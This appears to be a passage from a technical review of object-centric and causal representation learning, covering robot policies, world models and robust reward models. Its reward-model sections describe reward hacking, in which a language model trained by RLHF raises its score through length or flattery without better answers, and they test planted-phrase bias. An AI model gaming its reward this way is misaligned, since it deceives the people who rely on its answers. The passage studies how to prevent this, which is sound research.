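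Representing objects separately leaves out their context and the relations between them. OCB keeps a list for the whole image partly to preserve context, but that list brings back the background that an object-level method might be meant to exclude.

### Scene graphs as a way to keep relations

A scene graph records relations explicitly. *Reasoning in Computer Vision* (2025) defines it as a directed graph whose nodes are objects and whose edges are labeled relations, such as "holding" or "next to". In the driving example, an edge labeled "on" could connect the pedestrian to the crossing. A user could read this label, change it to "beside" and check whether the system still stops.

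Kori, Glocker and colleagues (2025) propose a causal version in *Unifying Causal and Object-Centric Representation Learning Allows Causal Composition*. They argue that models should treat interactions between objects as invariant mechanisms in a graph of objects, so that new combinations of objects remain causally consistent. In the arrow scenes, the graph could include a mechanism that turns the arrow towards the odd object, so moving the object would also turn the arrow. This position paper supports the proposal with definitions, conjectures and examples, but gives no evidence that such graphs work on photographs.

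An ordinary scene graph is not a causal graph. *LINA* (2025) notes that a scene graph can contain cycles, as when three people are all near one another, but the causal models it uses cannot. The edge "person on crossing" describes a position, not the effect of removing the crossing.

*CURVE* (2026) learns one encoding for each object and another for each ordered pair of objects. Seven objects have 42 ordered pairs, so its graph can be much harder to read than a list of objects. The pair encodings are also vectors of unnamed numbers, so the naming problem applies to them too.

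Named edges can be wrong. *Causal Reasoning Elicits Controllable 3D Scene Generation* (2025) uses a language model to draw a causal graph of objects and reports that some of the edges are false or physically unreasonable. For uncertain edges, the method moves an object to several candidate positions, renders the scene each time and uses a multimodal model to check whether the result is plausible. It then discards low-confidence edges. This tests whether a layout looks reasonable, which is weaker evidence than seeing what happens in a real scene.

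### Evidence from users

No published user study appears to compare scene-level and object-level units on the same images and task. Objects are plausibly easier for people to understand, but the evidence is mostly examples chosen by researchers.

Several studies cover parts of the question. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) showed 200 participants heatmaps over photographs with at least two objects, and asked which object the model was focusing on. This tests whether people can read a heatmap, and the same question applies to masks. *TraCE* (2026) asked 50 people whether explanations based on movement helped them understand a video model's predictions, but people can find an explanation helpful even if it is not faithful to the model.

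*VisionLogic* (2025) uses a more demanding design from earlier work by Colin and colleagues. Participants study images with explanations and the model's answers, then predict the model's answers on new images without explanations. People who have learned what the model relies on should predict its mistakes as well as its correct answers. The same design could compare slots against identified latents by showing two groups different explanations of the same model's predictions. Images with broken correlations, such as an empty crossing, would be the most informative test.

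## Do these methods help in reinforcement learning and reward modelling?

Spurious features can do more damage when a model's output guides further training. An image classifier only handles the images its users supply. In reinforcement learning, however, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward, so training favours any behaviour that scores well, even if it does so by exploiting a spurious feature.

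Suppose a scoring model rates an answer as q + 0.01·L, where q is its quality and L its length in words. The model learned to reward length because longer answers tended to be better in its training data. Those answers had 100 to 300 words, so length changed their scores by at most 2 points. Training a chatbot to maximise the score can cause a distribution shift, because the chatbot can write 1,000-word answers, which gain at least 7 points more for length than any answer in the training data, however bad they are.

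Object-level encodings have helped robots handle new textures and lighting, but have helped less reliably with clutter. Reward models that separate spurious features from relevant ones have been harder to mislead with planted phrases. The evidence that either kind of model has identified causes is much weaker than the evidence for these improvements.

### An object-centric world model

A world model predicts how an environment will respond to actions, so an agent can practise on the predictions. In *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Nishimoto and Matsubara (2026) build one from slots, as part of an agent called STICA:

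1. Slot Attention turns each image into five slots. A separate learned vector, the same at every time step, holds the static background and the agent's own body.
2. A transformer reads the past slots, actions and rewards, and predicts the reward and each slot's next state.
3. A policy network chooses actions and a value network estimates future reward. Both learn from predicted sequences of 15 steps.

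The encoder learns by reconstructing the image and by keeping its slots close to the transformer's predictions. Slots have no fixed order, so the method first pairs each one with the closest prediction.

The policy and value networks give each slot k a score p_k between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to matter. They multiply the decision's attention to that slot by p_k, then rescale the weights to sum to 1. Suppose a decision gives weights of 0.4 to a green target button, 0.4 to a harmless blue circle and 0.2 to its own token. With scores of 0.9 for the button and 0.1 for the circle, the weights become 0.60, 0.07 and 0.33. The networks also multiply the attention between slots j and k by p_j·p_k + (1 − p_j)(1 − p_k). This factor is only 0.18 for the button and the circle, so little information passes between them.

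Nishimoto and Matsubara state that by "causality" they mean dependency between tokens, not causal inference. An object that merely accompanies reward could therefore score as high as one that produces it.

They tested STICA on eight tasks from Safety Gym, a simulated 3D environment that the agent sees in first person. In the Goal tasks it drives to a green cylinder among obstacles, and in the Button tasks it presses the green button among yellow ones while cubes move around. The baselines, TWM, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, all encode the scene as a whole. These are the average rewards per episode, grouped by type of task:

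| Agent | Four Goal tasks | Four Button tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| STICA | 15.7 | 9.1 | 12.4 |
| DreamerV3 | 16.1 | 4.3 | 10.2 |
| TWM | 13.2 | 3.6 | 8.4 |
| TD-MPC2 | 4.6 | 2.9 | 3.7 |

STICA's overall lead over DreamerV3 comes entirely from the Button tasks. On the simplest Goal task, STICA scored 13.6 and DreamerV3 scored 19.1. Nishimoto and Matsubara suggest that a whole-scene encoding may be enough when there are few objects. The scores exclude the penalties for unsafe behaviour that Safety Gym was designed to measure.

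On a second benchmark with a fixed camera, STICA pushed an object to its goal in 33.3% of episodes, compared with 15.6% for the best baseline. On a simpler task of moving to a target, the difference was only one point. Nishimoto and Matsubara left out two tasks in which the target is the odd one out because they did not match the purpose of causal attention. Those tasks could have shown how the method performs when an object's relevance depends on the other objects.

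They also tested STICA with parts removed on two Button tasks. Replacing TWM's whole-scene encoding with slots helped only marginally. Transformer-based policy and value networks added a noticeable gain, the separate background vector added a modest one, and causal attention added a substantial one. Most of the improvement therefore came from how the agent used the slots.

The test layouts were new, but they came from the same random process as the training layouts. The experiments show that STICA learns quickly from limited experience, but they don't test its robustness to distribution shift.

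### Slots, patches and whole-image vectors in robot control

Robot studies test visual shifts more directly. They mostly use imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy demonstrations. The four studies here freeze the image encoder and train a policy on its output, so training the policy can't correct flaws in the encoding. A global encoder produces one vector for the whole image, while a dense encoder produces many.

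The broadest comparison is by Chapin, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features*. Their slot model adds Slot Attention to DINOv2 and carries information from one video frame to the next. One version learned its slots from COCO photographs and the other from robot videos. The table gives success rates on simulated tabletop tasks and on four tasks with a real robot arm:

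| Encoder | Simulated, new distractors | Simulated, new textures | Simulated, new lighting | Real, new distractors | Real, new textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3M (global) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VC-1 (global) | 6% | 0% | 23% | 3% | 2% |
| ResNet-50 (dense) | 4% | 0% | 22% | 15% | 10% |
| DINOv2 (dense) | 39% | 27% | 52% | 6% | 8% |
| Theia (dense) | 65% | 28% | 48% | 6% | 8% |
| Slots from COCO | 21% | 48% | 71% | 27% | 29% |
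| Slots from robot videos | 46% | 36% | 65% | 37% | 44% |

The cleanest comparison is between DINOv2 and the COCO slots, which share a backbone. In simulation, the slots raised the success rate by 21 percentage points with new textures and 19 with new lighting, but lowered it by 18 with distractors. On the real arm, they helped with distractors too. Each real-robot figure comes from about 48 trials, so 37% is roughly 18 successes and 6% is three.

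Chapin and colleagues attribute the model's poor performance with distractors to slot merging, in which features of a distractor leak into the slot for the target or the gripper. They trained a new policy for each number of slots they tested. Success with distractors rose from 34% with four slots to 60% with 20. But without distractors, success fell from 76% with ten slots to about 61% with more, probably because the extra slots split useful objects into parts. Even with 20 slots, the model's success rate with distractors was below Theia's 65%.

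They also tried outlines from a segmentation model, and the policy failed to learn. However, this version encoded only each object's appearance and left out its position, which a robot needs to grasp anything. The failure is therefore weak evidence against using outlines.

The size of the slots' advantage depends on the baseline. An earlier study from the same group, *Object-Centric Representations Improve Policy Generalization in Robot Manipulation* by Chapin, Dellandrea and colleagues (2025), has the same simulated results for most of the encoders but much lower results for DINOv2. Averaged over the three shifts, DINOv2 scored 18% in the earlier study and 39% in the later one, so the COCO slots' lead fell from 28 points to 7. The later study used dense DINOv2 features because they did better than global ones, which may explain the change.

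The 2025 study also used a cheaper real arm and five different tasks:

| Encoder | Familiar scenes | New distractors | New textures | New lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 50% | 8% | 22% | 32% |
| Theia | 32% | 32% | 28% | 22% |
| VIDEOSAUR slots from robot videos | 72% | 24% | 50% | 58% |

VIDEOSAUR is a version of DINOSAUR for video. It had the highest success rates with new textures and lighting, but its rate on familiar scenes was also much higher. Chapin and colleagues say it had the smallest drops under both shifts, but with new textures it lost 22 points and Theia lost only 4. With distractors, Theia lost nothing and had the highest success rate, but in the 2026 study's tests on the arm, Theia almost always failed with distractors. Neither encoder handled distractors consistently across set-ups.

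In *Is an object-centric representation beneficial for robotic manipulation?*, Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen (2025) test an older slot model, SAVi, on three simulated tasks. On pushing a cube, R3M succeeded in 88% of familiar scenes and SAVi in 69%. With new distractor colours, R3M fell to 26% and SAVi to 55%, but R3M stayed ahead with new backgrounds and new distractor sizes. SAVi was the only encoder to succeed at lifting a cube to a set position, and every encoder failed at putting it in a bin. SAVi, unlike R3M, had trained on images from these tasks, so the difference between them is not due to slots alone.

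*More Structure, Not More Capacity* by Li, Chapin and colleagues (2026), the newest study, varies the positions of objects but not their appearance. Slots reached 55.0% success on picking up and placing a cube, compared with 32.6% for a global vector and 31.7% for a dense encoding. However, the test positions came from the same random process as the training positions, so these results don't measure robustness to distribution shift. The dense encoding kept only 16 of the 196 patches in each view. A version with all 196 scored 1.0%, but memory limits restricted it to a single frame and one action at a time. Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters more than the number of vectors, but neither dense version provides a fair comparison.

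The slot policy stacked one cube on another in only 5.3% of attempts. In 72% of episodes the robot never grasped the cube, because its arm hid the cube from one camera and the slots had no memory of earlier frames. Alexandre Chapin and Liming Chen co-wrote all four studies, so no independent group has confirmed the results yet.

### Reward models and what they learn

A reward model is a model trained on human preferences to score responses. Its training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as preferred. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the usual loss is

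L_pref = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

Here y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. A score 2 points higher corresponds to an 88% probability of being preferred. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains a language model to produce responses with high scores. If the reward model has learned to favour length or flattery, the language model can raise its score without improving its answers, which is called reward hacking.

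Two recent methods split the encoding of a response into a part that determines the score and a part that is meant to hold features such as length or flattery. Both encode the prompt and response as a whole, with no separate vector for each sentence or claim. They therefore test the scene-level idea in text, and their results provide little evidence about object-level encodings.

### Splitting the encoding with a known spurious feature

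In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) assume that latent variables Z generate the text T through an invertible function, and that a surrogate S for the spurious feature, such as the response's length, is observable. The latents Z_S depend on S, and the latents Z_C are independent of it.

They prove that Z_C can be recovered as a block, up to an invertible transformation, from as few as two values of S. The main condition is that S changes the probability of every event that depends on Z_S. A second theorem needs no surrogate but uses several human labellers, whose scores are linear functions of different subsets of the latents. It recovers the latents that all the labellers share, so if they all prefer long answers, length counts as a genuine preference.

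Their method, CARD, uses the version with a surrogate. It first trains a variational autoencoder with the loss

L = −E[log p(T | Z)] + β·KL(q(Z | T) ‖ p(Z | S)) + λ·HSIC(Z_C, S)

The first two terms are the usual variational autoencoder terms, with a prior that depends on S. KL measures the difference between two distributions. HSIC measures statistical dependence, so the last term pushes information about S out of Z_C. A small network then learns to score responses from Z_C alone, using the usual preference loss.

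To imitate flattery, Ng and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to some responses, so that the phrase usually accompanied correct answers in training. They then weakened this link to varying degrees at test. In a second experiment, positive shoe reviews in the training data were about colour and negative ones about size. The table gives the lowest accuracy across the test conditions:

| Reward model | Planted agreement | Colour and size |
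|---|---|---|
| CARD | 63% | 60% |
| Regularised for invariance | 54% | 34% |
| Ordinary | 47% | 31% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

CARD did best in both cases, but only 5 points of its 29-point gain on the reviews came from discarding the spurious latents, Z_S. A reward model trained on all of CARD's latents reached 55%, compared with 60% for CARD and 31% for the ordinary model. Discarding Z_S mattered more for a separate measure of bias towards the concepts, which averaged 0.42 with all the latents and 0.15 with Z_C alone. The encoder and decoder used BERT and GPT-2, which are much smaller and older than current language models.

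### Splitting the encoding without naming the spurious feature

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* by Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) introduces CausalRM, which needs no surrogate. It starts from a language model's encoding h of the prompt and response, and computes 128 "causal" latents z_c and 512 "non-causal" latents z_nc from it. The score is a linear function of z_c. The assumption is that z_c can hold everything that determines human preference, while z_nc holds the rest. The main model minimises

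L_pref + λ₁·KL_c + λ₂·L_rec + λ₃·KL_nc − λ₄·L_adv

The two KL terms limit how much information each block can hold, and L_rec is the error in reconstructing h from both blocks together. L_adv is the preference loss of a second scoring layer, the adversary, which predicts the preferred response from z_nc. The adversary is trained to reduce this loss and the encoder is trained to increase it, which removes information about preference from z_nc.

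Yang and colleagues trained the reward models on maths solutions and dialogue, using language models with 7 billion parameters. Their baselines were an ordinary reward model and two others, GoalRM and InfoRM, that also try to filter the encoding. "Familiar" data come from the same collections as the training data:

| Measure | Ordinary | GoalRM | InfoRM | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response identified, maths, familiar | 67.9% | 68.3% | 66.1% | 70.1% |
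| Preferred response identified, maths, new | 83.0% | 82.2% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Preferred response identified, dialogue, familiar | 70.6% | 71.1% | 70.8% | 72.3% |
| Preferred response identified, dialogue, new | 59.7% | 60.7% | 59.8% | 62.3% |
| Correct maths answers after RLHF, familiar | 67.8% | 72.5% | 48.0% | 74.0% |
| Correct maths answers after RLHF, new | 83.1% | 88.5% | 49.9% | 89.6% |

CausalRM scored highest in every row, by 1.1 to 2.6 points. All four reward models were more accurate on the new maths problems than on the familiar ones, so that shift did not make the task harder. InfoRM did poorly after RLHF largely because the language model often stopped giving its final answer in the required form. In dialogue, another language model compared responses from a model trained with CausalRM and one trained with the ordinary reward model. In familiar cases, it preferred the CausalRM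 model's responses 54.8% of the time and the other model's 12.1% of the time, with ties in the rest.

For the flattery test, Yang and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones in training. If they added it independently, the preferred response was the one with the phrase in 94% of the pairs where only one response had it. At test, 30% of preferred and 30% of rejected responses had the phrase, so it no longer predicted which response was preferred. Accuracy on familiar dialogue fell by 1.7 points to 70.6% for CausalRM, and by 11.4 points to 59.2% for the ordinary model. The phrase signals compliance more than flattery, so the test shows that CausalRM resists a planted phrase, but not that it resists subtler forms of agreement.

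CausalRM's average score also varied little with the length of preferred maths solutions. The standard deviation across length groups was 0.03, compared with 0.14 without the split.

### Do the experiments test the causal assumptions?

Ng and colleagues directly tested recovery of the latents, but only on artificial data where the true latents are known. The true and learned versions of Z_C predicted each other with an average R² of 0.83, where 1 is perfect. The true latents behind text are unknown, so their text experiments measure accuracy and bias instead.

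Those experiments also seem to violate the theorem's central assumption. If S records whether the agreement phrase is present, and prompts with correct and incorrect user opinions are equally common, then 80% of training responses with the phrase are correct, compared with 40% of those without it. Correctness therefore depends on S, so by definition it does not belong in Z_C. The conflict is greater in the shoe reviews, where the topic reveals the sentiment. A representation fully independent of the topic could not contain the sentiment of the training reviews. CARD still beat the other models, perhaps because its penalty reduces the dependence on S without removing it.

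CausalRM has a different problem, which is that the adversary pushes the planted phrase out of z_nc, where spurious features should go, because the phrase predicts preference during training. The reconstruction term then favours storing the phrase in z_c. The limit on z_c restricts all information equally, and no term in the loss distinguishes a phrase that happens to appear in good answers from the quality of those answers. To make this distinction, IRM uses differences between environments and CARD uses the surrogate.

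On familiar dialogue with the planted phrase, removing CausalRM's limit on z_c lowered accuracy by 0.5 points, removing the limit on z_nc lowered it by 6.7, and removing both lowered it by 24.6. The limits clearly matter for accuracy, but these scores don't show what each block contains, so we can't tell from them where the phrase is encoded.

Planting a phrase is closer to a causal test than comparing lengths, because it changes only one feature of the response, while solutions of different lengths can differ in many other ways. The robot experiments have a similar strength, since a new table texture leaves the correct action unchanged. These tests can show that a model's output is stable under one chosen change, but not that its latents are causal. A more direct test for CausalRM would add the phrase to a response and check whether z_nc changes while z_c stays the same.
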